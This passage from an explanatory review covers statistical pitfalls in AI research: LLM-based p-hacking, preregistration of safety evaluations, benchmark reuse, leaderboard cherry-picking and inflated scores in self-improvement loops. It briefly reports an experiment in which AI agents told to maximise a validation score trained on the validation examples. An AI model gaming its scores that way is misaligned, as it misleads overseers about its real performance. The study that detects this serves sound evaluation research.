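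Human labels offer better protection. In Baumann and colleagues' tests, using 100 human labels alone brought the false-positive rate down to about 10%. Statistical methods that use human labels to correct the model's errors could lower it to 5%, but their rate of missing real effects was up to 60 percentage points higher than that of simply mixing the two kinds of labels. Baumann and colleagues also recommend preregistering every model, prompt and setting, and reporting all the results. This prevents a researcher from choosing among the registered combinations afterwards, but not from trying them all before registering.

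### Waiting for the next model

Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, propose preregistering experiments on models that have not yet been released. The researcher uses current models to settle the prompts, settings and analysis, then registers them along with a rule for which future models are eligible. The result that counts comes from the first eligible model released after registration, so nobody outside the company developing that model can have tuned the experiment to it.

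They tested the idea on two tasks with no true effect. In one, a model judged whether each of 100 peer reviews from 2020 was written by AI. Almost certainly none were. In the other, a model compared 100 pairs of food diaries from consecutive days and said which day had fewer calories. The second day is lower about half the time, but a dishonest researcher could try to push that figure up and credit a diet programme.

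Thomas and colleagues ran both tasks in 11 configurations on 20 models from four companies. Some configurations hinted at the desired answer, some changed the randomness settings, and some put ten items into one prompt. They counted a hack whenever a result reached a fixed threshold, then checked whether the same configuration also reached it on the next model. The last row of the table follows from their full results.

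| | Peer reviews | Food diaries |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Desired answer | Written by AI | Second day lower |
| True rate | 0% | 50% |
| Threshold for a hack | 3% | 53% |
| Hacks | 23 | 44 |
| Hacks that failed on the next model | 17 (73.9%) | 32 (72.7%) |
| Hacks as a share of all valid results | 12% | 24% |

The diary threshold, 53 out of 100, is very low. A model guessing at random would reach it in about 31% of runs, so many of these hacks may have been luck. A configuration that had hacked one model hacked the next 27% of the time, hardly more than the 24% for all valid results. Choosing a configuration for its past success therefore gave the researcher almost no advantage, which is how preregistration should work. But the result is weak evidence about prompts that really do bias a model.

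The peer reviews are a harder test, where hacks carried over 26% of the time, about twice the overall rate of 12%, so some of the bias transferred. Four of the six hacks that carried over came from putting ten reviews into one prompt. Claude Sonnet 4.6 labelled 11% to 13% of the reviews as AI-written in that format, but none when given them one at a time.

Thomas and colleagues also followed their own protocol. They registered the experiment on 25 March 2026, and xAI released the first eligible model, Grok 4.20, six days later. Seven configurations had hacked the latest model before registration, and six of them failed on Grok. With only seven cases, the true failure rate could plausibly be from about 50% to 97%.

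A researcher who tries to beat the protocol can register the configuration with the strongest result on the current model, or the one that has produced hacks on the most models so far. With either strategy, at least 60% of hacks still failed. The protocol also seems to reduce statistical power only slightly. When Thomas and colleagues resampled the diaries to create a real effect, tests on the next model detected it about as often as a second run on the same model did. The wait for a new model was typically about ten days.

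Waiting for a newer model would not be enough, because four of the six models released after the registration could still be hacked with at least one of the 11 configurations. A researcher who hadn't committed to a plan could have searched for one that worked.

### What a new model can't catch

Repeating an experiment on a new model doesn't protect against a bias that all models share. If every language model tends to mislabel polished human writing as AI writing, a false result caused by that bias will appear again with the next model. Companies train their models on much of the same text, so shared biases are likely. Comparing the models' labels with human labels can reveal a shared bias, provided people don't have it too.

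A researcher could also register several plans privately and publish only the one that worked. If each plan independently had a 27% chance of working on the next model, five plans would give an 80% chance of at least one success. Registries make this harder. AsPredicted blocks near-identical submissions, and the Open Science Framework makes plans public after a set period.

The protocol also works only when the researcher is using the model to measure something else and can replace it with another model. A researcher who wants to know how a particular released model behaves can't find out by testing its successor.

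Vaccaro's template is more useful for these experiments. Researchers use it to record the exact model version, the full text of every prompt, the sampling settings, and the rules for refusals and retries. They must say which analyses are confirmatory, and if they plan to test several models or prompts, they must list and report them all. They also disclose how many prompts and models they tried beforehand. Vaccaro concedes that dishonest researchers can lie about this, but argues that a dated record makes lying riskier. When researchers are honest, the disclosure is valuable because readers have good reason to distrust a result from a prompt chosen after 15 others were discarded.

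Some AI researchers already publish evidence of when they fixed their plans. *Information Limits and Attractor Dynamics in Economies of Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) has a public, dated record of its plan and three amendments, one made because a provider rejected the planned temperature setting. For *Stable Answers, Unfinished Reasoning* (2026), a study of when a model can safely stop reasoning early, the researchers computed a hash of their plan, a code that changes if anyone edits the file. No rule met their strictest standard, and they reported this instead of relaxing the standard. They acknowledge that they kept the hash in their own files, not in an independent registry. Even a public record, which can show that the plan came before the reported runs, can't rule out earlier runs that went unreported.

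### Are safety evaluations preregistered?

Independent researchers have preregistered some safety evaluations. *No Task Fails Every Time* (2026), an audit of the damage that AI agents do while carrying out tasks, used four models to develop the tests and held others back. The researchers fixed their criteria before querying the held-back models, and did not use them even to fix bugs. They later tested Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5, but left these results out of the main totals because the plan had classed such tests as exploratory.

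The most thorough example is a trial of whether AI helps beginners with laboratory work that someone could misuse to make a virus. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, randomly assigned 153 people to use either the internet alone or the internet and language models for eight weeks. They registered the trial before participants began, and the detailed statistical plan later, but before they knew who had used AI. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of AI developers, partly funded the trial.

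They kept the primary outcome, which was completing three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI managed this (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). But they changed several other things:

- On the second day they added an easier standard for moving on from the first task, because few people were passing it.
- They cut the amount of DNA required for a partial success in another task from 5 micrograms to 1, before anyone submitted a sample.
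- They lowered the threshold for successful virus production to a fifth of the original, after the trial had ended, because participants had received too little material to reach it.
- They replaced the planned statistical test with one better suited to small numbers.

The researchers made the last two changes without knowing which participants had used AI, so they couldn't choose whatever favoured one group. This blinding guarded against the problem of forking paths, as keeping to the original plan would have.

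The plan also limited what the researchers could claim. Among people who attended nearly every session, AI users did significantly better at growing cells (p = 0.025). In the planned main analysis, which included all participants, the difference was not significant (p = 0.059). The researchers did not correct for testing four tasks, arguing that each measured a separate skill. That would be reasonable if they gave each result equal weight, but in their summary they single out cell growth, the most favourable one. A Bonferroni correction would have required a p-value of at most 0.0125.

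The main danger in a trial like this is missing a real effect, and preregistration does not increase power. So few people finished the core tasks that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. In an analysis they labelled post hoc, the researchers estimated the improvement on a typical task at 1.4 times, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

Experts and skilled forecasters had also recorded predictions, which the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* examines. They expected 27% of the AI group and 12% of the internet group to complete the core tasks. METR (2026), which evaluates AI models and helped run the trial, considers these forecasts a very useful reference point. Without them, people could easily have claimed afterwards that the result was no surprise.

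No company's decision to release a model depended on the trial. METR notes that developers usually have only days or weeks between finishing a model and releasing it, and that four leading models came out during the trial. It suggests running such trials about twice a year to check the faster tests, and advises developers to think in advance about which results would trigger new safeguards.

Developers have enough time to preregister their faster tests. They could apply the next-model protocol to safety by publishing the tests, the pass marks and the number of attempts before training a model, when no results exist. But no developer or government institute appears to have publicly registered all three for a release decision.

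Developers have made partial commitments. Amazon, for example, has promised not to deploy a model that crosses a critical capability threshold without appropriate safeguards. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) points out that Amazon doesn't commit to pausing development, and that its promise may not cover use inside the company. Developers also keep a lot of freedom under a threshold if they can still choose the tests and when to stop testing.

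Governments have started to take some of these choices away from developers. Defense One (2026) reports that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has launched a voluntary programme in which the agency provides unseen test data, sets the metrics and scores the results. Its first tasks involve image analysis in quantum science, genomics and public safety, not the dangerous abilities that developers' thresholds cover. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a request for comments on draft guidance, notes that consistent practices for AI evaluation are only beginning to emerge.

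Carro, Burnell and colleagues also found no established protocol and proposed one in *PREP-Eval v1.0*. Evaluators would file their goals, methods and planned analysis in a dated public record before collecting the full data, then explain every deviation in the final report. The worked examples include a plan for red-teaming GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020.

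## How often can a benchmark be reused before its scores mislead?

A registered plan stops an evaluator from choosing among analyses of one model, but it doesn't limit how many models a developer runs on the same test. If a developer tries many models and reports the best score, noise in the scores means that the best one tends to overestimate its model's performance, an effect called the winner's curse.

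### The best of several tries

A benchmark score is an average over a limited set of questions, so it differs by chance from the model's true score, which is the average it would get over all questions of that kind. The standard error is the typical size of this difference. For a model that would answer 75% of all such questions correctly, the standard error on a test of 1,000 questions is about 1.4 percentage points.

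Suppose a developer has K versions of a model, all with the same true score μ. Version i scores μ + σZ_i, where σ is the standard error and Z_i is random noise from a standard normal distribution. On average, the best score is

μ + σ × E[max(Z_1, …, Z_K)]

| Versions tried (K) | Average excess of the best score, in standard errors |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 |
| 10 | 1.54 |
| 27 | 2.00 |
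| 100 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 |

If a developer tests 27 equally good versions on 1,000 questions, the highest score overstates that version's performance by about 2.7 points. This excess grows slowly with the number of versions. Testing 1,000 versions instead of 27 adds only another 1.2 standard errors.

The table applies when luck affects each version's score independently. Versions that answer the same questions share some of their luck, since an easy set of questions raises all their scores. Shared luck doesn't affect which version scores highest, so choosing the best inflates the score less. If the correlation between any two versions' scores is 0.75, the inflation is half what the table shows.

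### 27 versions before Llama 4

Chatbot Arena is a website that rates AI models by having people compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) showed that developers could test several versions of a model there privately and publish only one version's score. From January to March 2025, they sampled the site's contests and asked the anonymous models who had trained them. They traced 27 private versions to Meta, all from shortly before it released Llama 4, and 43 when they included the separate vision leaderboard. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, whose models compete on the site.

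A rating based on 3,000 votes has a standard error of about 6.3 points, so the best of 27 equally good versions would gain about 13 points by luck, a small advantage equivalent to winning 51.8% of votes against an equal opponent. But when Singh and colleagues simulated versions that differed in quality, testing 20 of them raised the best score by about 50 points.

LMArena, which operates the site, disputed this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It put the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and said the gain shrinks to nothing as new users vote. It also objected that an earlier simulation, which showed a gain of over 100 points, had used an arbitrary figure for how much the versions differed.

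The two estimates measure different things. Suppose the versions' true ratings have a standard deviation of 20 points, a value Singh and colleagues use as an illustration. The best of 27 would then score about 42 points above the average version. About 38 of those points would reflect a better model by the voters' standards, and only 4 would be luck. LMArena is therefore right that the published rating would barely overstate how well the released model does on the site. But a developer with one entry cannot pick the best of several, so it can rank below a competitor whose models are worse on average. Votes are also only a proxy for quality, and selecting heavily on them favours whatever the voters like.

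Singh and colleagues also entered two identical copies of a Cohere model. One scored 1069 and the other 1052, with four other models ranked between them. LMArena correctly replied that the margins of error overlap, but a developer with many entries can exploit this kind of noise.

Willison (2025), in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, complained that the operators' first reply didn't address cherry-picking, and asked them to publish how many versions a developer had tested. The site's current policy, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), doesn't require this. Developers can still test several versions privately, but if they release one, Arena marks its score as preliminary until enough people have voted on it after release. These new votes are a good way to correct for a developer picking a version whose private score was lucky. A rating based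 only on new votes would exclude that luck, but if Arena pools them with the old ones, 3,000 new votes only halve the boost from luck in the first 3,000.

### A guarantee for models fixed in advance

A benchmark's owner may want a limit on how wrong any score could be, not just an average. For one model and n questions, each scored between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that the score is off by more than ε:

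P(|score − true score| > ε) ≤ 2e^(−2nε²)

For k models, the union bound behind the Bonferroni correction applies again. The chance that at least one score is off by more than ε is at most 2ke^(−2nε²). Setting this equal to an acceptable failure probability δ and solving for ε gives

ε = √((ln k + ln(2/δ)) / 2n)

With probability at least 1 − δ, all k scores, including the best one, are within ε of their true values. The table uses δ = 0.05.

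| Models (k) | Largest error with 1,000 questions | Questions needed to keep the error at 4.3 points |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 4.3 points | 1,000 |
| 1,000 | 7.3 points | about 2,900 |
| 1,000,000 | 9.4 points | about 4,700 |

Testing a million models as accurately as one therefore takes less than five times as many questions. Blum and Hardt (2015) proved in *The Ladder* that the error of any method of estimating the best score must grow at least in proportion to √(ln k / n), where k is the number of models and n is the number of questions.

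### How feedback breaks the guarantee

The guarantee only covers models that developers chose without looking at the test results. People normally reuse benchmarks adaptively, which means they use earlier results on the same data to decide what to test next. A developer sees which version did well and builds the next one from it, as does an AI system that modifies itself using its benchmark score.

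A simple attack on a test with 1,000 yes-or-no questions and secret answers shows how much difference this makes. The attacker submits 1,000 sets of random guesses, keeps the roughly 500 that score above 50%, and then submits their majority vote on each question. Each of those sets beats chance only slightly, but the vote combines their small advantages. The final submission scores about 71% on the test but would get 50% on new questions. That 21-point error is about three times the 7.3-point limit for a thousand models fixed in advance.

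The attacker made only 1,001 submissions, but the last one depended on which of the first 1,000 scored above 50%. Those 1,000 results could come out in 2^1000 ways, each leading to a different vote. The union bound has to cover every model that the feedback could have led to, just as a valid p-value has to account for every test on the forking paths. With k = 2^1000, the bound only limits the error to 59 points, which is too loose to be useful.

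### The reusable holdout and the Ladder

The safest solution is to use a new set of questions for each submission, but the data needed then grows in proportion to the number of submissions. In 2015, researchers found two methods that need less data and still provide a guarantee about the scores' accuracy by limiting what the feedback reveals.

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) developed the reusable holdout in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*. It is an algorithm for checking models repeatedly against held-out data, which are kept out of development and used only to check the result. Each time a developer asks how accurate a model is, the algorithm compares the model's accuracy on the training data and the held-out data. If the two roughly agree, the developer receives the training figure, which reveals almost nothing new about the held-out data. If they differ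 by more than a threshold, the developer receives the held-out figure with random noise added.

The algorithm also adds noise to the threshold, so that replacing any single held-out example would hardly change the probability of any answer. This property, called differential privacy, prevents a developer from fitting a model to the peculiarities of individual examples. Each disagreement uses up part of a fixed budget, while agreement uses very little of it, so a developer who rarely overfits can ask a very large number of questions.

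Blum and Hardt designed the Ladder for machine-learning competitions, where participants need to know only their best score so far. The Ladder works as follows:

1. Score each new submission on the hidden test data.
2. If it beats the participant's previous best by more than a margin η, publish the new score, rounded to a multiple of η.
3. Otherwise, show the previous best again.

Scores run from 0 to 1, so a participant can improve by more than η only about 1/η times, however many models they submit. A short list of when the improvements came and what the new scores were therefore captures all the feedback. After t submissions there are at most (4t/η)^(1/η + 2) possible histories of feedback, and a union bound over them covers every model the participant could have built. With the best choice of η, the error after k submissions is at most on the order of (log(kn)/n)^(1/3), whereas the error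 of a leaderboard that publishes every score can grow in proportion to √k.

The worst-case guarantee is still weak at realistic sizes. With 1,000 submissions and 100,000 test questions, it allows an error of about 7.5 points, compared with 0.7 if the participant had fixed all the models in advance. The Ladder does better in practice. When Blum and Hardt attacked both types of leaderboard, the conventional one quickly became inaccurate, while the Ladder's scores showed only a small bias. On real submissions to a contest on the website Kaggle, the Ladder's rankings did not differ significantly from Kaggle's own.

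A participant with several accounts gets feedback on each one. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) calculates that the test data needed grows in proportion to the number of accounts. Blum and Hardt describe a stricter version that uses one Ladder for each rank instead of each participant and doesn't depend on people sticking to one account.

### Why did ImageNet hold up?

Researchers tuned image classifiers on the same ImageNet test images for years, without adding noise to the scores or using a Ladder, so according to the theory they could have overfitted badly. In 2019, Benjamin Recht and colleagues collected new test images for ImageNet and for a smaller benchmark, CIFAR-10, following the original procedures. Models did noticeably worse on the new images, but their ranking stayed mostly the same. If reuse had caused the drop, the most recent models, which benefited from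 the most feedback on the old images, should have lost much of their lead.

Rebecca Roelofs and colleagues reached a similar conclusion the same year from more than 100 Kaggle competitions. Participants see scores from one part of the test data during a competition, and Kaggle bases the final ranking on another part. The researchers compared the two sets of scores and found little sign of substantial overfitting.

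Several explanations have support:

- *Researchers behave like the Ladder.* If they pay attention only to clear improvements over the previous best, they ignore most of the information in the scores.
- *Models resemble one another.* Two unrelated models that each get 75% on 1,000 questions would disagree about which ones they got right on 37.5% of them, and the gap between their scores would have a standard error of 1.9 points. If they disagree on only 10%, it is 1.0 points, so luck has less room to pick the wrong winner.
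- *ImageNet has 1,000 categories.* A random guess is nearly always wrong, so the majority-vote attack learns much less from each submission than on a yes-or-no test.
- *People use feedback in limited ways.* They may give most weight to recent results or stay close to their first idea, which leaves them far less adaptive than an attacker.

All four reduce the number of models that the feedback could have led to, but none is easy to test on human researchers, who can't forget what they have seen.

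### Strategies that fit in 32 tokens

A more direct approach is to measure how much information from the test it takes to specify the winning model. Arora and Zhang (2021), in *Rip van Winkle's Razor*, define a model's description length as the fewest bits that would let an informed but unbiased referee reproduce the result. The referee knows the field as it stood when the test set appeared, but nothing that happened since. If b bits are enough, there are at most 2^b possible models, so the union bound applies with k = 2^b, however many models the developer tried.

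Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, turned this into an experiment with AI agents, which forget everything between runs. One agent, a Claude Opus model, developed a machine-learning model over up to several hundred rounds and received a score on validation data after each. A second agent condensed the strategy behind each improvement into a prompt of at most 32 tokens, the word fragments that language models read. A third agent received only that prompt, the training data and some starter code, and had to rebuild the model.

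Across eight tasks, including image classification and language modelling, the rebuilt model came within 5% of the original or beat it in 38 of 41 cases. With an empty prompt, the third agent did no better than the first agent's first attempt, so the prompts carried useful information. One language-modelling strategy involved about 30 choices and still worked when compressed to 16 tokens, but not to 8.

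The formal guarantee for these prompts is loose. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and 5,000 validation examples, it limits the error only to about 20 points. The guarantee treats every 32-token string as equally likely, although most are gibberish and the agents used a narrow technical shorthand.

In a second experiment, which gave a better guarantee, Bertran and colleagues replaced the score with a single bit indicating whether the agent's model was the best so far. The resulting models did as well on held-out data or slightly better. The experiment allowed 50 submissions and seven improvements. By the seventh improvement, there are about 14 million possible feedback histories, which limits the gap between a model's benchmark score and its true performance to 4.7 points with 5,000 examples. A sharper formula for classification tasks lowered this limit to between 0.6 and 2.5 points. The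 actual gaps, measured on held-out data, were at most 1.9 points.

The researchers also tried to make the explanation fail by letting agents see the validation examples and telling them to maximise the validation score at all costs. Many agents trained on those examples, and at 38 of 102 checkpoints the validation result was more than 10% better than the held-out one. An agent with a 128-token prompt reproduced none of these 38 results and all but 6 of the other 64, so the test caught all the serious overfitting with few false alarms. It would not necessarily catch a program that exploits a flaw in the scoring, because such a trick can be short.

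These results support the explanation from description length, but they could miss overfitting inherited from earlier research. Unlike a referee unaware of the last decade's work, Claude learned from years of papers about methods that work on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and some of those methods may have survived because they suited these datasets. This kind of overfitting would raise both the validation and held-out scores and leave no gap between them, because both sets of examples came from the same datasets. Bertran and colleagues acknowledge that their controls don't fully rule out contamination from earlier training, and suggest using data collected after the language model's training ended.

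### Benchmarks with several criteria

The Ladder works because a single ranking produces few new best scores. Many benchmarks for language models now report separate results for several tasks, and users can weight them as they like. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (Allouah and Duchi, 2026) shows that this can remove much of the Ladder's protection.

Suppose three models have error rates on two tasks of (10%, 90%), (40%, 40%) and (90%, 10%). The second is the best if both tasks count equally, and the third is the best if only the second task matters. Each new model sets a record under some weighting, so the developer learns something new about the test data each time. The number of records can grow exponentially with the number of criteria.

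For a fixed number of criteria and a fixed accuracy, the number of test questions needed grows with log k, where k is the number of submissions, as in a test with one score. But once the number of criteria is a large enough multiple of log k, the number of questions needed in the worst case grows with √k. Going from 1,000 submissions to a million would then require about 32 times as many questions instead of twice as many. The √k growth holds even if the leaderboard publishes no scores and only names a nearly best model under each weighting of the criteria.

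Allouah and Duchi tested a version of the majority-vote attack on four real benchmarks. They chose two language models with different strengths and submitted thousands of routers, programs that randomly send each question to one of the two models. A final router then followed the majority vote of the successful ones. They ran the attack with two kinds of feedback. Under single-score feedback, the attacker saw an overall score only when it set a new record. Under multi-criteria feedback, the attacker saw the task results of every router that no earlier submission had matched or beaten on all tasks. The table shows how often the final router took first place on the reused questions but not on held-out ones.

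| Benchmark | Submissions | False winners, single score | False winners, several criteria |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HELM Capabilities | 32,768 | 56.0% | 93.2% |
| LiveBench | 2,048 | 76.0% | 88.4% |
| HELM Lite | 32,768 | 0.8% | 99.2% |
| Open LLM Leaderboard | 32,768 | 61.2% | 100% |

No final router took first place on the held-out questions. The single-score results are also poor on three of the four benchmarks, partly because the attacker learned of every new record, however small. When the researchers hid improvements of less than half a point on HELM Capabilities, the rate of false winners fell to 8.4% with a single score and to 66.8% with several criteria.

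The Frontier Ladder adds noise and publishes a result only if it is clearly better under at least one weighting of the criteria. It needs far fewer questions than the worst case when there are few criteria, but the number needed still grows as √k when there are many.

Ordinary developers don't submit thousands of random routers, and Allouah and Duchi leave open how often normal work causes the same problem. But ImageNet's good record came from a test with one main score, so it is weak evidence that a benchmark with ten criteria will stay reliable through as much reuse.

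### Comparing many models at once

Readers of a leaderboard usually want to know whether one model is better than another. With K models there are K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so four models give six comparisons. If none of the four is better than the others, six independent tests at the 5% threshold would produce at least one false positive 26% of the time. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) reports a rate of 19% in simulations where the models answered the same 400 questions. The rate is below 26% because comparisons that share a model tend to produce false positives together. A Bonferroni correction reduced it to 4%.

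Mandujano Reyes recommends starting with a single test of whether the models differ at all. Repeated-measures analysis of variance does this by comparing the spread between models with the noise left after accounting for differences in question difficulty. If the result is significant, a corrected test of each pair follows. One option is Tukey's test, which is based on how large a gap chance would produce between the best and worst of K equally good models. With six models and many questions, a gap must be about 2.85 times its standard error to be significant, compared with 1.96 for a single pair and 2.94 under Bonferroni. Tukey's test is exact only when every model answers the same questions and the questions are independent. Holm's procedure also works in other cases.

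Six small open models scored between 23.8% and 29.1% on 1,497 questions from MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning. Five of the 15 pairs of models differed significantly before correction for multiple comparisons, and three did after it. With another reasonable statistical model, one of those three just missed the corrected threshold (p = 0.0034, threshold 0.0033), so whether a difference remains significant after correction can depend on the statistical method.

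The correction should cover every comparison the ranking implies, not only those a paper mentions. *evalci* (2026), which presents software for such tests, applies Holm's procedure to all 36 pairs among nine models on MMLU, an older test with 14,042 questions. Three of the eight gaps between neighbouring models were not significant. Some new benchmarks include the correction, such as *PerfArena* (2026), which ranks models by how well their code performs and corrects for all 78 pairs on each measure. But one of its two competitions has only 10 problems, which leaves little statistical power to distinguish the models.

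In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) use a benchmark's own results to estimate how much the leader's score is inflated, which pairwise tests don't show. For SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks, they repeatedly drew 268 tasks at random, with repeats allowed, and ranked 173 entries on each draw. They recorded how far the winner's score on the draw exceeded its score on all 500 tasks, averaged this over 5,000 draws, and scaled the result down to allow for the smaller sample.

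In a snapshot from February 2026, two entries shared the lead with 79.2%, and the method estimated the inflation at 0.9 points. The inflation would have been nearly 5 points if all 173 entries had been equally good and independent, but most were too weak to win by luck and many failed the same tasks. Even 0.9 points is more than seven of the 13 increases in the top score during 2025.

The same draws show how uncertain the ranking is. The top three entries came first in 30.5%, 29.0% and 26.4% of draws. Xu and colleagues place 13 entries in the top group, using the range of ranks each entry occupied in 80% of draws. With a 95% range, the group grows to 24.

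Across 14 benchmarks, the estimated inflation of the top score ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points. The largest figure came from a LiveBench test with only 50 tasks, where 19 of 81 models shared the top group. In a check that ranked models on half of each benchmark's tasks and scored them on the other half, the correction reduced the average error in the winner's score from 2.38 to 0.73 points. The correction only accounts for luck in which tasks the benchmark includes. A score could still be too high after correction if the developer tuned the model on those tasks or published the best of 27 versions.

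## Can AI training correct for the number of changes it tries?

Some AI systems now run self-improvement loops, in which a language model proposes changes to its own instructions, tools or code, and a program scores each new version on a small set of questions. If the best new version beats the current one, it becomes the starting point for the next round, which usually reuses the same questions. Most loops accept any higher score, a rule known as greedy acceptance, without correcting for the number of changes tried.

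*PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) describes such a loop as p-hacking itself. Suppose a change alters the result on one question in five, equally often for better and for worse, so true accuracy stays the same. On a 40-question test, the new version will score higher about 43% of the time. Greedy acceptance, which keeps any change that scores higher, is therefore like a significance test with a 43% threshold instead of 5%, and a long run repeats that test hundreds of times. Proposing several changes per round further increases the risk of accepting one that doesn't help.

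### How much of the winner's lead is luck?

Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, model a single round as follows:

1. The loop proposes K changes, whose true effects on accuracy vary with standard deviation s.
2. It measures each effect on n questions. Each measurement contains an error specific to that change, with standard deviation e, and an error c that all the changes share because the loop compares them with the same current version.
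3. The measured effects therefore vary around their shared error with standard deviation σ = √(s² + e²). The share of this variance that comes from real differences is h² = s²/σ².
4. The highest measured effect exceeds the average of the K by about σκ, where κ is the expected maximum of K standard normal draws (1.03 for four changes, 1.77 for 16). A share h² of that lead is real, and the rest is luck.

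On average, the winner's measured gain exceeds its true gain by

(1 − h²) × σ × κ + E[c]

The last term is zero if the questions are new. Suppose the true effects have a standard deviation of 5 points, and e is 7.1 points with 16 questions and 1.8 points with 256.

| | 4 changes, 16 questions | 16 changes, 16 questions | 4 changes, 256 questions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Winner's measured lead over the average change | 8.9 points | 15.3 points | 5.5 points |
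| Real part | 3.0 | 5.1 | 4.9 |
| Luck | 5.9 | 10.2 | 0.6 |

Trying more changes increases both the real improvement and the luck in the chosen change's score, so a wide search can be worthwhile even though it makes the score less believable. Testing each change on more questions removes most of the luck and helps the loop pick a better change.

The formula describes the best-scoring change whether or not the loop accepts it. The measured scores of accepted changes can be more misleading. If a change lowers the true score by 10 points and the measurement has a standard error of 10 points, the change will look like an improvement 16% of the time. In those cases the measurement is too high by about 15 points on average.

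Hu and Tang checked the model on runs where they also scored every proposed change on 600 held-out questions. Its prediction of the share of the winner's lead that was real was off by 0.064 on average. With 16 questions, between 1% and 51% of the lead was real, depending on the model and task.

### The optimizer's curse

The same overestimate affects anyone who chooses the option with the highest estimated value. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that such a person should expect to be disappointed even if every estimate is unbiased. With three equally good options, the expected disappointment is 0.85 standard errors. It shrinks when the options' true values differ, because estimation error is then less likely to determine which one is chosen. Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction puts it at 0.54 when neighbouring options are one standard error apart, and at 0.07 when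 they are three apart. The original paper gave 0.22 and 0.00 because of a simulation error.

Their remedy is to combine each estimate with prior knowledge of how much the true values vary. This pulls the estimates toward their average, as the multilevel model did with the eight schools. In the first column of the table, it would multiply the winner's lead by h², or one third, reducing it from 8.9 points to 3.0. A loop can estimate h² from its own records. When Hu and Tang did this with 16 questions, the winners' average lead went from 5.0 points too high to within 0.6 points of the true figure.

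A better estimate doesn't always lead to a better choice. If all the estimates are equally noisy, correction shrinks them by the same proportion and their ranking stays the same. Gelman makes this distinction in *The optimizer's curse* (2026), using "curse" to mean an over-optimistic estimate rather than a bad decision. In *Valuing Winners* (2026), Berman, Zhang and Zhao found that several corrections gave more accurate estimates of the winner's value in simulated product experiments, but choosing the highest raw score worked best for picking a good treatment.

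The ranking can change when some estimates are noisier than others. A commenter on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* imagines ten boxes of gold coins, each labeled with an estimated count. One box is accurately labeled 50. The labels on the other nine can be wrong by about 20, and the highest is 60. Those nine boxes each contain 45 coins, so the box labeled 50 is the best choice.

Shrinkage can also lead a loop to reject every change. If the average proposal is harmful, a small measured gain is more likely to be luck than improvement. With independent errors, the loop should accept a change only if its measured gain is above −μe²/s², where μ is the average true effect of a proposal. If proposals lower the score by 5 points on average and the other figures are as in the example, the threshold is 10 points with 16 questions and 0.6 points with 256.

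### Stricter rules in a preregistered experiment

Hu and Tang tested whether a stricter rule leads to a better final system. They finished their written plan 13 minutes before the first run. Small Qwen2.5 language models rewrote their own instructions over 20 rounds, with four proposals per round and the same questions throughout. The tasks were sorting questions by type (TREC), sorting bank customers' messages (Banking77) and solving school mathematics problems (GSM8K).

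When the loop accepted changes greedily using 16 questions, its final score was 13 to 20 points above its accuracy on 600 held-out questions. With 256 questions, the gap was 1 to 5 points. On Banking77 with 16 questions, the loop's score rose by 12.5 points while true accuracy fell by 0.6 points, a drop small enough to be chance.

None of the three stricter rules did better than greedy acceptance over whole runs. The table shows their results with 16 questions.

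| Rule | What it requires | Final accuracy compared with greedy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bayes gate | A positive gain after shrinkage, using a prior from pilot runs | −2.1 points |
| Select-then-confirm | The winner on one half of the questions must also win on the other half | −1.6 points |
| McNemar test | A significant improvement at the 5% level | −7.4 and −12.3 points on TREC, for the smaller and larger model |

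The first two differences could be due to chance, but the 95% interval for the Bayes gate runs from −4.3 to 0.1 points, which nearly rules out a benefit. The gate did worst on GSM8K, where its prior came from a single pilot run.

Low statistical power is one reason the rules failed. The models started from a one-sentence instruction, and on TREC at least 75% of first-round rewrites improved it. In later rounds, only 4% to 39% of rewrites improved on the current version, depending on the model and task. A strict test with 16 questions can easily miss the early improvements, which make up much of the loop's potential gain.

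Greedy acceptance may also become stricter on its own, an effect that Hu and Tang call lock-in. If luck on the reused questions added 10 points to the current version's score, a new version has to overcome those 10 points to replace it. Consistent with this, the measured gains of changes accepted after an earlier winner were 5.2 points too high with 16 questions, less than the 9.7 points the model predicts for new questions. The experiment didn't isolate lock-in as the cause.

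More test questions sometimes helped where stricter rules didn't. Going from 16 to 256 questions raised the true gain on TREC from 13.7 to 24.2 points for the smaller model and from 14.0 to 20.4 for the larger one, but made no clear difference on GSM8K.

Hu and Tang found the same inflated scores in GEPA, an existing program for improving a model's instructions. With 16 validation questions, GEPA's scores implied a gain of 38.8 points on TREC, where the true gain was 19.2, and 18.8 points on Banking77, where the true gain was 1.2.

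The most useful correction was a final check that scored the first and last versions on 64 questions the loop had never used for selection. This removed the average bias and reduced the typical error in the reported gain from 15.5 points to 5.7, using about a tenth as many evaluations as the loop. The remaining error is still too large to confirm a gain of a few points, which would take several hundred questions.

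### Limiting false acceptances

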